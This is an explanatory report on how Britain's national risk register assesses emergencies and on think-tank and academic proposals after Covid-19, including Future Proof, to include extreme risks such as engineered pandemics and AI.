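# Think-tank and academic proposals for putting extreme risks into national risk registers

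## How a national risk register works and what it leaves out

A national risk register is a government's list of the emergencies it considers serious enough to plan for, with an estimate of how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. Britain keeps its list in two versions. The National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) is classified, and departments and local emergency planners work from it. The National Risk Register (NRR) is the public version, first published in 2008. The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026*, came out in July 2026 and has 95 entries, including terrorist attacks, heatwaves and a failure of the national power grid.

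National risk registers have tended to omit events that are very unlikely, far off or without precedent, and since 2020 a fairly small group of researchers has tried to change that. In Britain, most of the proposals come from three organisations. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is a think tank that works on how governments handle extreme risks. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk is a research centre at the University of Cambridge, co-founded by the astronomer Martin Rees, who sits in the House of Lords. The Future of Humanity Institute, at Oxford until it closed in 2024, did much of the early academic work on threats to humanity's survival. The proposals share some authors, including Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Oxford institute who co-wrote several of them.

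### From a department's proposal to a plan

A methodology paper by the UK government (2024), which the public inquiry into Covid-19 released, describes the process in detail. The paper is undated, but it treats accidents and attacks together over a two-year horizon, as the 2019 NSRA did.

A department that wants to add a risk writes a case for it and cites its sources. A steering group of officials then considers whether the scenario has consequences that no other entry captures, whether it is much more likely than entries with similar consequences, and how adding it would affect planning. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that ran the whole process, chaired this group. A risk that does not qualify goes onto a list of "risks under review", and officials reconsider it later.

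Every accepted risk has an owner, usually a department, which starts by writing a reasonable worst-case scenario. This is a challenging but plausible version of the risk, based on intelligence reports, data or historical precedent. A common rule makes the risks comparable. Without one, one department might submit its worst flood and another its average cyberattack. The river flooding scenario in the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) is a two-week event in a large urban area, with electricity and telecommunications out for several weeks. For pandemic influenza, the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 2* described a scenario with half the population infected and between 20,000 and 750,000 additional deaths.

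The owner then fills in a spreadsheet with the scenario's likelihood and its effects, which include deaths, evacuations, economic cost, public outrage and the loss of water or transport. Each effect gets a score from 0 to 5, and the secretariat combines these into one impact score. In the 2015 edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 3* took a plain average of five kinds of harm, but in the 2026 edition the score depends mainly on the most severe effects. Impact and likelihood are now both scored from 1 to 5, with a likelihood of 1 meaning a chance under 0.2% and 5 meaning over 25%. The current pandemic scenario, which involves a pathogen nobody has yet identified, scores 5 for impact ("catastrophic") and 4 for likelihood (5–25%).

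In the 2019 system, the secretariat sent the risks that cut across most departments to independent review groups, which could object to the assessments. There were separate groups for natural hazards, cyber security, the economy and behavioural science, among others. The secretariat could also challenge a department's scores itself.

Officials then plot every scenario on a matrix of likelihood against impact, which determines the kind of planning it gets. The Government Office for Science's *Blackett Review of High Impact Low Probability Risks* (2012) gives the rules for the National Risk Assessment, a predecessor of today's NSRA. Risks high on both scales need specific plans. For risks with high impact and low probability, ministers decide case by case whether a specific plan is worthwhile. Generic planning covers everything else. Officials work out the consequences that many risks share,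 such as mass casualties or a long power cut, and turn them into planning assumptions so that local responders can prepare for them whatever the cause.

### Where the line ran before 2020

In July 2020 researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Future of Humanity Institute told Parliament that the NSRA left out anything rarer than once in 100,000 years. The official methodology paper bears them out, with one qualification. For natural events and accidents, there had to be evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year. For attacks, a department could instead show credible evidence that somebody had both the intent and the capability, and that Britain was vulnerable. (At one point the paper gives 1 in 100,000 as 0.00001%, which is a hundred times too small. The right figure is 0.001%.)

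The likelihood test excluded any risk with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year, however many people it would kill. A chance that small is negligible for most emergencies, but not for the very largest. If a disaster that would kill everyone in Britain, about 67 million people in 2020, had exactly that chance, the expected toll would be 670 deaths a year, and the chance of it happening within a century would be about 1 in 1,000. A slightly rarer disaster of the same size would be left off the register, even though its expected toll would be almost the same.

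The wording of the test also put the burden of proof on whoever wanted a risk included. If half the experts estimate the yearly chance of some catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and the other half at 1 in 1,000,000, the average is about 1 in 20,000, well above the threshold. But a cautious official could reasonably reply that the higher figure lacks good evidence, and "not enough evidence to be able to assess it" was one of the paper's stated grounds for leaving a risk under review.

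The NSRA's time horizon also limited what it included. It covered only risks that might occur in the next two years, a period that a minister also gave in a written answer in September 2019 (UK Parliament, *Emergencies*). The Government Office for Science had put the horizon at five years in 2012, and the government has since gone back to five for non-malicious risks. For a danger that stays constant, such as an asteroid strike, the horizon made little difference to inclusion, because the likelihood test was yearly anyway. It mattered more for growing dangers, because a technology that is harmless today and could be lethal in eight years would fail a two-year test every time officials ran it, until the danger was close.

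Roger Hargreaves defended the two-year timeframe to a House of Lords select committee in *Risk Assessment and Risk Planning* (2020), six weeks after becoming director of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat. He argued that officials can be more specific over a short period, as planners need them to be, and that most preparations can improve a great deal within two years or less. He said slow problems such as climate change and antimicrobial resistance belong to policy departments rather than emergency planners, and that the government assesses them elsewhere.

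The matrix's impact scale had a ceiling. The methodology paper leaves the numerical bands to an annex, but the Cambridge and Oxford researchers put the top score, 5, at roughly 1% of the population dead. If they are right, the top band began at around 670,000 deaths in Britain. The upper end of the influenza scenario would score a 5, and so would a plague as deadly as the Black Death, which killed 30% or more of the population and would today mean some 20 million dead. The ceiling could also have affected which risks were selected, because officials could leave out a risk whose impact resembled that of a likelier one, and a capped scale makes very different impacts look alike.

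Even when a risk made the register, its owner left the worst versions out of the scenario. The UK government still defines a reasonable worst case as the worst plausible version of a risk after excluding highly unlikely extremes. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Future of Humanity Institute quoted the clearest account of how officials applied "reasonable" before 2020, which the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson gave to a Commons committee in 2011. The true worst case, he recalled, was a bird flu that passed between people and killed 60% of those infected. Planners thought this "almost unpreparable for", so they used the Spanish flu of 1918, which the health service could plan for at a tolerable cost. That may well be a sensible basis for buying ventilators, but the same scenario also fixed the risk's place on the matrix, so the estimate of how bad a pandemic could get depended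 partly on what the state could afford to prepare for.

Hargreaves's general defence was that the NSRA is a guide for people who prepare for emergencies. He told the peers that it was not "a scriptwriting meeting for a Hollywood disaster movie". He said a large meteor strike was "right at the cusp", but officials left it out because they could not meaningfully assess it or plan for it. He thought some of the more extreme risks were better left to academics. This is a fair answer if the register is only a planning aid, because a local fire service gains nothing from an entry on human extinction. But Hargreaves also described the NSRA as the objective basis on which ministers compare risks and decide where to spend money. When a risk is left out, nobody can use its score to argue for funding, and the academics who study it have no budget for dealing with it.

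### Extreme, global catastrophic and existential risk

The proposals use three terms for the dangers they want on the register. *Extreme risk* is the umbrella term for high-impact threats of global reach. A *global catastrophic risk* is a risk of very great loss of life or value across the world; many papers set the threshold at the death of 10% or more of humanity, about 800 million people today. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, even if some people survive.

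Definitions of extreme risk vary. Beckstead and Ord's *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (2014), written for the government's Chief Scientific Adviser, covers risks that threaten the "premature extinction of humanity", which is narrower than the definition above. The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) notes that no single definition is generally accepted and adopts a broader one that includes national and even regional events. A very bad flood in England could be an extreme risk under the Lords' definition while falling far short of a global catastrophe.

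Risks at the top of this range fit the register's format badly, partly because of the thresholds and partly because the format depends on precedent. Departments write their scenarios from data and past events, which don't exist for an unprecedented catastrophe. There can be few precedents for the most extreme risks, and none for human extinction.

The probabilities are also uncertain, often by a factor of ten or more. At a discussion recorded by the Foundation for Science and Technology (2010), the statistician David Spiegelhalter agreed that extreme risks of this type were "at the limits of science" and that the difficulty lay in putting numbers on them. A matrix reduces each probability to a single number, so it can show that a risk is unlikely but not that half the specialists think it a hundred times more likely than the other half do.

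The format also requires each risk to have a department that owns it. Floods have an obvious owner, but an engineered pathogen that spreads worldwide would fall to health officials as an outbreak, to the security agencies as an attack, and perhaps to nobody while the issue was still what laboratories should be allowed to do. A department also has to propose a risk before it can be added to the register, and proposing a new one creates more work for that department.

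### What the Blackett Review recommended in 2012

The government had heard part of this before. In autumn 2010 its Chief Scientific Adviser, John Beddington, convened a panel of outside experts to ask how to minimise "strategic surprises" from high-impact, low-probability risks. The Ministry of Defence and the Cabinet Office had commissioned the work. The panel, which included Spiegelhalter and specialists in insurance, volcanoes and engineering, met three times over nine months. The Government Office for Science wrote up the results as the Blackett Review, which made seven recommendations for all departments and four for the Cabinet Office alone.

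The panel recommended involving more outside experts in risk judgements generally, strengthening expert scrutiny of the National Risk Assessment, and keeping a database in each department of specialists on the risks it was responsible for. On method, it asked for probabilistic analysis where the data allowed, supplementary techniques to inform the scores, and attention to linked and compounding risks, citing Fukushima, where the damage escalated through a chain of dependencies. It asked departments to improve their early warning systems, learn from near misses, and find ways to tell whether their precautions worked. The remaining two recommendations concerned communication and the balance of spending between rare and common risks.

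The panel argued that experts are reluctant to consider scenarios outside their "comfort zones", and may reject evidence because their colleagues would find the idea too improbable. An annex attributed this to scientific training, which teaches researchers to worry much more about false positives, claims that turn out wrong, than about false negatives, real effects they failed to report. That bias is reasonable in a journal, but in a risk assessment it means that the people best placed to raise an alarm have learned not to. The panel therefore suggested methods that make experts confront unlikely scenarios, such as red teaming, in which a group sets out to find the weaknesses in a system or plan.

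Later papers cite the Blackett Review as a precedent, but it only partly supports their proposals. Their calls for outside expertise repeat it almost exactly, and the 2020 submission quotes its overall finding that government needed more external experts and a "readiness to consider unlikely risks". However, none of the Review's eleven recommendations asks the Cabinet Office to drop the likelihood threshold, and its annex on the National Risk Assessment mentions the exclusion of extremely unlikely scenarios without objecting to it. The panel wrote that planners should look twenty to thirty years ahead as well as five, but did not make this a recommendation. It also did not propose a new senior official responsible for risk across government, which the 2020 submission called for.

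### How to grade what governments did

Uptake here means what a government did about a request, and it has five grades. The government *adopted* the request if it did substantially what the authors wanted. It *adopted it in part* if it did only some of this, or did it for only some risks. It *replaced it with something else* if it addressed the same problem in another way. It *declined* if it said no. The request is *unanswered* if there is no public reply or action.

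None of these grades shows that the proposal caused the change. Officials regularly revise the register for their own reasons. The UK government's *Summary of Changes to the National Risk Register January 2011 Edition* (2012) records that they added severe space weather and two kinds of volcanic eruption in 2012, eight years before the reform packages covered here. Covid-19 also gave everyone reason to seek similar changes at the same time, after the register had estimated that a new infectious disease could cause up to 100 deaths.

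The wider use of outside experts shows how hard it is to assign credit. The Blackett panel recommended it in 2012, and the Cambridge and Oxford researchers also asked for it in July 2020. That November, Hargreaves told the Lords that his unit was already exploring how academics might volunteer evidence for the next NSRA instead of waiting to be invited.

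## The Cambridge and Oxford critique after Covid-19, 2020

In 2020 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee sought evidence on Britain's handling of Covid-19 and asked specifically about the National Risk Register. Three researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity Institute replied in July. Sam Hilton was a former civil servant who had worked on nuclear safety and financial stability. Toby Ord had written *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, and Haydn Belfield managed academic projects at the Cambridge centre.

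The Cambridge and Oxford researchers wanted to explain why the 2017 register, then the latest edition, had estimated that an emerging infectious disease could cause "up to 100 fatalities" in Britain. They concluded that the assessment process made such mistakes inevitable, might well have missed other risks, and was "not fit for purpose".

### Interviews and comparisons

The three interviewed current and former civil servants from several departments, including government scientists. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, submitted to a House of Lords committee in February 2021, Hilton said that there were about a dozen interviewees and that most of the interviews took place before the pandemic. The officials' complaints were therefore mostly not made in hindsight, but a dozen people are too few to show how widespread the complaints were.

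The officials said it was hard to raise an unfamiliar risk or find money for long-term prevention. They said that ministers cared most about what might happen during their own time in office, and that decision-makers did not engage until an analyst could point to something concrete. The authors attributed the NSRA's short time horizon partly to this. As they understood it, politicians had not used the longer-term information researchers had compiled, so officials had little reason to keep producing it.

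The authors then looked at how companies manage risk. In what they considered best practice, a company writes two worst-case scenarios for each risk. One assumes no precautions, so that managers can compare the sizes of different risks. The other shows the damage that would remain after precautions, so that managers know how much harm they are accepting. The authors argued that the government's reasonable worst-case scenarios served neither purpose. Companies were also moving towards vulnerability assessment, in which managers judge how well their existing defences would cope with a risk and pay less attention to its likelihood. The authors said it was unclear how well this would work for a whole country. Many firms also had a Chief Risk Officer, a board-level executive responsible for risk across the firm, but the British government had no equivalent.

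The authors thought Britain's risk assessment more comprehensive than most other governments', and the 2019 Global Health Security Index had rated Britain among the countries best prepared for a pandemic, though it found health security weak everywhere. They still found foreign practices worth copying, such as Switzerland's practice of sending its risk assessment to academics for a second opinion. They also reported that the Civil Contingencies Secretariat had 94 staff, compared with 330 in its Swiss equivalent, 435 in South Korea's and 670 in Norway's. This comparison is weak evidence, because the agencies do different jobs and two of the figures came from Wikipedia. The authors themselves said it was hard to tell from outside whether money was the problem.

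### The diagnosis and the five recommendations

Hilton, Ord and Belfield objected to the risk assessment's two-year horizon, its 1 in 100,000 threshold, its use of recent events to estimate likelihood, and its scenarios, which depended on what the state could cope with. They thought officials relied too heavily on information from inside government. They had also heard that departments overstated or understated their own risks to change their priority, a concern that Parliament's science office had raised in 2019.

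They also complained that a department owned each risk, but nobody outside the department checked that its plan was any good. The pandemic influenza plan was long and detailed, yet contained no discussion of lockdowns. For protective equipment the government had relied on just-in-time contracts, which failed when every country needed the same supplies at once.

The submission made five recommendations:

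1. Improve the management of all serious risks, and don't just prepare for another pandemic.
2. Lead an international effort, by encouraging governments to commit a share of GDP to risk prevention, convening a network of government risk officers and sharing good practice.
3. Make sure the NSRA captures novel, future and low-probability risks. Officials could stop actively excluding them, make more use of red teaming and tabletop exercises, and consult more outside experts.
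4. Review the assessment process against the best practice in business and elsewhere. This could mean vulnerability assessments, published numerical forecasts, and worst-case scenarios for before and after precautions.
5. Create an independent Chief Risk Officer, with a unit that assesses risks, helps departments to plan, makes ministers responsible for particular risks and holds them to account.

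The third recommendation matters most for extreme risks, but it is not very specific. The authors complained that two years was too short, but they did not propose a new horizon, a lower likelihood threshold or a separate category for extreme risks. They wrote only in a footnote that considering such risks "would likely require an extended scale for impact", and did not include this in the recommendations. Because much of the detail is only what the review "could involve", a government could claim to have met the request by holding a few more workshops.

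The submission was more definite about the Chief Risk Officer. The new unit would ideally report to Parliament and an independent audit body, while departments would still own their risks and the Cabinet Office would still coordinate the response to crises. The submission gave no budget for the unit, but a costed design followed in 2021.

### How officials arrived at "up to 100 fatalities"

The authors had to infer the figure's origin largely from old public registers. The public inquiry into Covid-19 has since published many of the classified documents, so readers can now follow most of the steps.

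Officials divided human disease into two entries, pandemic influenza and emerging infectious disease. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, they wrote a pandemic-sized scenario only for influenza. In the 2014 assessment, that scenario involved 750,000 deaths.

For everything else, officials chose SARS as their precedent, the coronavirus that infected over 8,000 people worldwide in 2002–2003 before health authorities contained it. In the 2014 entry, the Department of Health's *Emerging infectious diseases* (2024), they assumed that returning travellers would bring the infection to Britain and pass it to their families, close contacts and hospital staff. They allowed for 2,000 casualties and a fatality rate of up to 10%, or at most 200 deaths.

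They then estimated the likelihood at between 1 in 200 and 1 in 20 over five years. They reasoned that new diseases often pass from animals to people but few then spread easily between people, and that the H5N1 bird flu had so far shown no sign of doing so. This may have been a fair estimate for another SARS, but they gave no separate likelihood for a new disease, other than influenza, that spread as widely as influenza.

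The 2016 assessment widened the range to 101 to 1,000 deaths. But the 2017 public register gave figures of several thousand people with symptoms and up to 100 deaths, a lower death toll than in any of the classified assessments from 2014, 2016 and 2019.

The Department of Health's *Pandemic Influenza* (2023), a summary sheet from about 2016, records high confidence in the influenza assessment but low confidence in the one for emerging diseases, which officials thought "unlikely to present a wider threat" through sustained spread. In the department's *Risk assessment template* (2018), officials based an estimate of 200 casualties and 40 to 70 deaths on South Korea's 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus. They added that both numbers could be higher or lower, depending on how easily the disease spread and how quickly doctors recognised it.

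The final 2019 entry, the Department of Health's *Emerging Infectious Disease* (2024), describes "an emerging respiratory coronavirus infection" that might cause a global outbreak. Its worst case is still 2,000 casualties and 200 deaths. The government had therefore included the right family of virus in its worst case shortly before Covid-19, but by February 2021 Covid-19 had killed more than 500 times as many people in Britain as in that scenario.

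Part of the gap between the two disease entries came from an inconsistency that the July submission did not identify. The influenza scenario assumed that countermeasures would fail, while the emerging disease scenario assumed, as the UK Covid-19 Inquiry pointed out, that contact tracing and infection control would work. The 2019 estimates were 820,000 deaths for an uncontrolled influenza epidemic and 200 for a controlled epidemic of an emerging disease. This inconsistency is good evidence for the authors' proposal of separate scenarios for before and after precautions, because officials would then have had to make the same assumption for both diseases.

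The documents support some of the authors' explanations better than others. Officials did rely on recent outbreaks and did associate pandemics with influenza. The authors also thought that officials had chosen disease scenarios the health service could manage. That fits influenza, but the figure of 200 seems to have come directly from the SARS data. Contrary to the authors' claim that relevant academics were not consulted, the health department asked its expert committee, the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens, and the department's 2014 entry says that the committee endorsed the figures. The inquiry found that in 2013 the committee had called such an outbreak probable but had warned that beyond this "no estimate of likelihood or impact could at this stage be suggested". If so, the department's entry omitted the committee's caveat.

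The civil servants Hilton interviewed thought the 2017 estimate was justifiable on the evidence then available. Hilton disagreed, citing, among other work, a 2016 World Economic Forum report in which a SARS-like disease could kill tens of millions. The inquiry accepted that influenza was the greatest risk and that a SARS-sized scenario belonged in the assessment. But it found that a coronavirus pandemic had been foreseeable, and called the lack of a scenario for one "a fundamental error".

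The inquiry also found evidence supporting the critique of oversight. Between 2008 and 2019, the risk assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The inquiry asked for the plan several times, received only internal plans from public health agencies, and was not satisfied that a national one had ever existed. An outside auditor who asked to see the plan in 2010 would have discovered the same problem ten years before Covid-19.

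The case gives much less support to the third recommendation, on the time horizon and the likelihood threshold. Emerging infectious disease was on the register all along, with a likelihood far above the 1 in 100,000 threshold, but the scenario for it was wrong. A two-year horizon was not to blame either, because the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register Of Civil Emergencies* (2017) looked five years ahead.

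### Three groups of disease

In an appendix the authors showed how officials could have classified diseases by how they behave, whatever the pathogen:

| How it spreads | How deadly it is | Suggested model | In the 2017 register? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easily; essentially uncontainable | Low but significant fatality rate | The 1918 influenza, while allowing for other pathogens | Only as influenza |
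| Less easily; containable | High fatality rate | SARS or Ebola | Yes, as emerging infectious disease |
| Very easily; uncontained | High fatality rate | The Black Death, or a scenario that experts develop by red teaming | No |

Covid-19 would have gone in the top row, with influenza. A planner using that row would have prepared for a fast-spreading respiratory disease without relying on an influenza vaccine, which the government expected to have four to six months into a pandemic.

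*UK science, research and technology capability and influence in global disease outbreaks* (2020), a response to the same Commons inquiry by the Royal Society of Edinburgh, Scotland's national academy, noted that the register did not explicitly mention coronaviruses and suggested more specific disease categories. That would not have been enough, since the 2019 entry's scenario was explicitly a coronavirus and still assumed 200 deaths.

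The critique's main concern was a disease that spreads like influenza and kills a large share of those infected. If the 30 million people who fall ill in the 2016 influenza scenario died at the rate of about 35% that the health department gave for MERS, there would be 10.5 million deaths, 14 times as many as in the influenza scenario. In the critique's view, such an outbreak was plausible and the government was ignoring it, unless work was going on in secret.

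Officials later linked pandemics less closely to influenza. The Department of Health and Social Care's classified entry *Pandemic* (2024) covers any novel pathogen and assumes no particular route of transmission.

### What a longer horizon or a lower threshold would change

If a disaster has a steady 1% chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens at least once is 2.0% over two years and 9.6% over ten. A longer horizon raises this probability for every steady risk but doesn't change their ranking, so officials learn nothing new about priorities from it.

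A growing danger might have a 0.05% chance of occurring in each of the next two years and a 2% chance in every year after that. Its chance would be 0.1% over two years, a twentieth of the steady risk's, but 15% over ten years, which is higher than the steady risk's. It would still have qualified for the register, because 0.05% a year is fifty times the likelihood threshold, but officials would have ranked it far too low.

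The example only works, however, because we stipulated the 2%. Somebody has to forecast it, and a department that wanted money could make almost anything look urgent by assuming a steep enough rise. The harm done by a short horizon depends on how long preparation takes. If defences take six months to build, officials can safely wait until the danger is close, but they can't if defences take eight years. Hilton made this point about floods and wildfires, which may require significant planning or infrastructure.

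The likelihood threshold, by contrast, kept risks off the register altogether. It would have excluded a catastrophe with a 1 in 200,000 chance each year of killing 60 million people, which amounts to 300 expected deaths a year. The 2019 entry for emerging disease qualified with no more than 10 expected deaths, based on 200 deaths and a likelihood of at most 5%.

Hilton, Ord and Belfield also compared the threshold with the rules for nuclear power stations. By their account, the safety regulator asks operators to bring the risk of death for any one member of the public below 1 in 100,000 a year. They called the NSRA's threshold inconsistent with such care. The comparison is weaker than it looks, since a catastrophe just under the threshold would also give each person a yearly risk of death below 1 in 100,000, even if it killed everybody. But a power station's operator has to reduce the risk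 to below the limit, whereas officials left a catastrophe below the threshold out of the NSRA.

One reasonable objection to the arithmetic is that when a probability is mostly guesswork, so is the number of expected deaths. If the 1 in 200,000 is a hundred times too high, the 300 deaths a year become 3. People can also invent any number of catastrophes with tiny probabilities that nobody can check, so a usable register needs some limit. Hilton answered that the threshold depends on the same guesswork, because an assessor must estimate how rare a risk is before excluding it as too rare. He preferred to put more weight on vulnerability, which officials can examine without knowing the odds. Officials would still have to decide which vulnerabilities to examine, and neither the July submission nor Hilton's later evidence offers a rule for this.

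### Scenarios that planners can use

The main reply to the critique is that planners need scenarios they can actually prepare for. The critique quotes Neil Ferguson's account of why planners chose the 1918 influenza as evidence against the system, but his account can also be used to defend it. No health service could keep enough intensive care beds for the deadlier bird flu that planners passed over, and a hospital manager would probably have shelved such a scenario. Extra scenarios also take work. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat until August 2020, told the inquiry that her unit did not realistically have the capacity for multiple pandemic scenarios.

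The Cambridge and Oxford critics objected that officials then used these planning scenarios to compare the sizes of risks. It can be sensible to plan for the largest event that responders can handle, but it is a mistake to present that event as the largest possible. The health department had not quite made that mistake, since its influenza sheet from about 2016 said that pandemics "significantly more serious" than the scenario were possible. But the scenario still determined influenza's position on the matrix and the assumptions that other planners used.

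Writing one scenario for before precautions and another for after would help separate the two uses, but it would not be enough. The influenza scenario already assumed that precautions had failed, and it was still much milder than the bird flu. Officials would also have to judge from medical evidence alone how severe the disease could be, and only then consider what they could afford to do about it.

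The value of preparing also depends on which measures planners consider. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry criticised planners for concentrating on coping with mass illness and giving little thought to stopping the disease from spreading. Extra hospital beds would do little against a virus that killed 60% of those infected, but the worse the virus, the more it is worth spending to detect it early and contain it. Hilton gave the example of a volcanic eruption large enough to stop food production around the world. He cited research suggesting that governments could prepare cheaply by storing mushroom spores and wood-eating bacteria, which people could then eat. Officials could only find out whether this would work by studying a risk that their threshold excluded from the register.

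### What Hilton and Baylon added

In November 2020 Hilton and Caroline Baylon, another research affiliate at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, published a longer version through the centre, *Risk management in the UK*. They took a gentler tone, presenting the shortcomings as opportunities for improvement and saying that no risk assessment looks perfect in hindsight.

Hilton and Baylon also changed the central idea from the novel, future and low-probability risks listed in the July submission to "high-uncertainty risks", whose likelihood is difficult to estimate. This better describes Covid-19, because officials had little idea how bad it could be, even though the danger was not especially rare.

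The paper makes six recommendations. One is now devoted to outside expertise and suggests that an independent body review the whole NSRA. The paper is also firmer than before on rare risks, explicitly calling for the NSRA to include low-probability and emerging risks, though it still specifies no time horizon. The Chief Risk Officer proposal is slightly weaker. In July the new unit was ideally to report to Parliament, but in November it was to have "a degree of independence from Ministers".

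Hilton restated much of the paper in his evidence to the Lords and corrected an important detail. The July submission had put the top of the impact scale at roughly 1% of the population, but Hilton's later table puts it at just over 1,000 deaths. The lower figure is probably right, since the health department's 2014 entry scores 200 deaths as a 3, which matches Hilton's table. Each band in the table covers about five times as many deaths as the one below. Hilton calculated that Covid-19 would have scored 7 or 8 if the scale had continued in the same way. By the same method, a plague that killed 20 million people would score 11. The real scale stops at 5, so both get the same score as an accident that kills just over 1,000 people.

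Outside medicine, he found that the financial crisis scenario in the December 2020 register appeared to be ten times less likely and 10,000 times less damaging than in other government estimates, one of which put the cost of a crisis at 63% of GDP. He described the "three lines of defence" that many companies use, in which staff across the business own the risks, a Chief Risk Officer oversees them, and auditors with some independence check that the system works. In this model, Britain had departments for the first line and very little for the other two.

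The December 2020 register was the first public edition since the critique. Resilience First (2021), a business resilience organisation, reviewed it in January and thought some of the Cambridge criticisms still applied. The government had added disinformation as a new risk, but it still scored likelihood only over the next year, and the department responsible for each risk still decided what counted as a "reasonable" worst case.

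## Future Proof and the Cambridge resilience submission, 2021

In 2020 Hilton, Ord and Belfield asked for a Chief Risk Officer but did not say how large the office should be or what it would cost. In June 2021 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and colleagues, 2021), which gave a single yearly cost for a wider reform centred on such an office. It made 19 recommendations for the next twelve months and priced about half of them. The lead authors were Toby Ord and the think tank's two heads: Angus Mercer, a former policy adviser at the Department for International Development, and Sophie Dannreuther, a former strategy consultant in the Cabinet Office. Hilton contributed the section on risk management and Belfield the one on research funding.

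The timing explains why the proposals included costs. In March 2021 the government had published the Integrated Review, its plan for security, defence and foreign policy, which promised a national resilience strategy covering "low-probability, catastrophic-impact events". Outside experts were reviewing the NSRA's method, and the Treasury was about to set departmental budgets in a spending review. A costed proposal had some chance of being included in the strategy, the NSRA review or the budgets.

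### Why biosecurity and AI

Future Proof defined extreme risks as having global reach but applied the definition loosely. It referred to preparing for the "next extreme risk event" after Covid-19, which killed far less than 1% of humanity. It also devoted a recommendation to Britain's electricity grid, although a grid failure in one country is a national disaster unless something wider causes it, as a severe solar storm might.

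Future Proof gave only biosecurity and artificial intelligence their own chapters, because policymakers paid them much less attention than climate change and nuclear weapons, perhaps the best-known extreme risks. It graded the government's existing effort by traffic light, giving biosecurity amber to red, the worst mark in the report, and AI amber. Its main concern in biology was pandemics that people cause, by accident or attack. On AI, it argued that systems already in use could contribute to an extreme risk, and that a future system with human-level abilities and the wrong goals would be one in itself. Its requests included a single body responsible for all biological threats, screening of DNA orders, government tracking of AI progress and a commitment to keep AI out of nuclear command systems.

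The choice also fits Ord's estimates. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, which he compared to Russian roulette when the Future of Humanity Institute announced the report. *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach* (Ord, 2021) breaks this figure down by cause, giving 1 in 10 for AI whose goals conflict with ours and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, but only 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics. *Three lines of defence*, an earlier version that Ord sent to a House of Lords committee, calls these "rough personal estimates" and adds that other experts would differ. Even so, his estimate for AI would have to be a hundred times too high for the risk to equal his estimate for nuclear war.

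Spread evenly over a century, a 1 in 30 chance is about 0.034% a year, which is 34 times the NSRA's likelihood threshold of 1 in 100,000. The figure for AI is about 105 times the threshold. An official who accepted Ord's estimates could not have used the threshold to exclude either risk, though it would still have excluded supervolcanic eruptions, which he puts at 1 in 10,000 per century. But the NSRA also required evidence, and one philosopher's judgement probably wouldn't have qualified. The authors also expected the dangers from technology to grow, so the annual chance within the NSRA's two-year horizon would have been lower than these averages.

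### Three criticisms of the NSRA

Ord and colleagues thought Britain identified risks reasonably well by international standards. They had three complaints about the NSRA:

- It did not sufficiently capture risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate, because it tended to exclude future and low-probability risks.
- It could confuse decision-makers about how it divided up risks and how uncertain its scores were. They singled out the unclear definition of a "reasonable worst-case scenario".
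- It needed a robust vulnerability assessment, in which officials would ask how effective and how well documented the existing defences were.

The first two complaints came from Hilton and Baylon's paper of the previous November. Vulnerability assessment was an old request too, but the authors now described it in more detail. Assessors would consider the strength of existing precautions, the state's ability to manage a crisis, how far the threat came from outside, and how quickly it would develop. They would then combine the vulnerability and severity ratings, so that likelihood counted for less. The question about documentation might have exposed the missing SARS plan.

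The authors called for "updating the NSRA" in the heading of their main recommendation, but the text below it was nearly all about institutions. They wrote only one thing about the assessment itself, that the review of its method was a chance to give extreme risks "appropriate focus". They did not say how many years ahead officials should look or how unlikely a risk could be and still qualify.

### Units, an office and an institute

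The authors spent most of their effort on the three lines of defence, the model from industry that Hilton had described to the Lords. They thought departments managed ordinary risks quite well and extreme ones much less well, so the first line was to be new teams inside departments, which they called Risk Ownership Units. Each would have two to six civil servants. Ord listed eight:

| Unit | Where it would sit | Officials | Yearly cost |
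|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Business department | 3 | £260,000 |
| Biological security | Health department or the new health protection institute | 6 | £514,000 |
| Extreme climate change | Business or environment department | 3 | £259,000 |
| Defence and cyber security | Ministry of Defence | 3 | £272,000 |
| Electricity grid | Business department or Civil Contingencies Secretariat | 2 | £182,000 |
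| Research on extreme risks | UK Research and Innovation, the public research funder | 3 | £248,000 |
| Management of extreme risks | Civil Contingencies Secretariat or Treasury | 2 | £182,000 |
| International work | Foreign Office | 2 | £172,000 |

The units would belong fully to their departments, and ministers would still answer for the risks. The last three units would commission research, reform the government's own procedures and work with other countries, but would not be responsible for a particular risk. No unit on the list would be responsible for nuclear war as a whole. Ord split it between the defence unit, which would keep AI out of nuclear command, and the Foreign Office unit, which would strengthen the international inspectors.

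The second line was an Office of Risk Management under a Chief Risk Officer. Ord costed the office at £999,000 a year for 11 staff, including a salary of £120,000 for the officer. The officer would be responsible overall for risk management across government, and could assign a risk to a minister and hold that minister to account. The office would check whether departments' plans were adequate, help improve weak ones, train officials and run the vulnerability assessments.

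In Britain officials answer to ministers, so it would be unusual for an official to give ministers tasks and then assess their work. Ord wanted someone very senior in the role, with vocal support from politicians and from the Cabinet Secretary, who heads the civil service. He also wanted the officer's team to be a public body at arm's length from ministers, but ideally to grow out of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, which was part of the Cabinet Office. These two aims seem hard to reconcile. *Future Proof* proposes no penalty for a minister who ignores the officer.

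In his evidence to the Lords, Ord had proposed giving this job to a Deputy National Security Adviser for extreme risks, who would also have run the NSRA and worked within an existing hierarchy close to the Prime Minister. The new title made the post sound more corporate, and the cost stayed the same.

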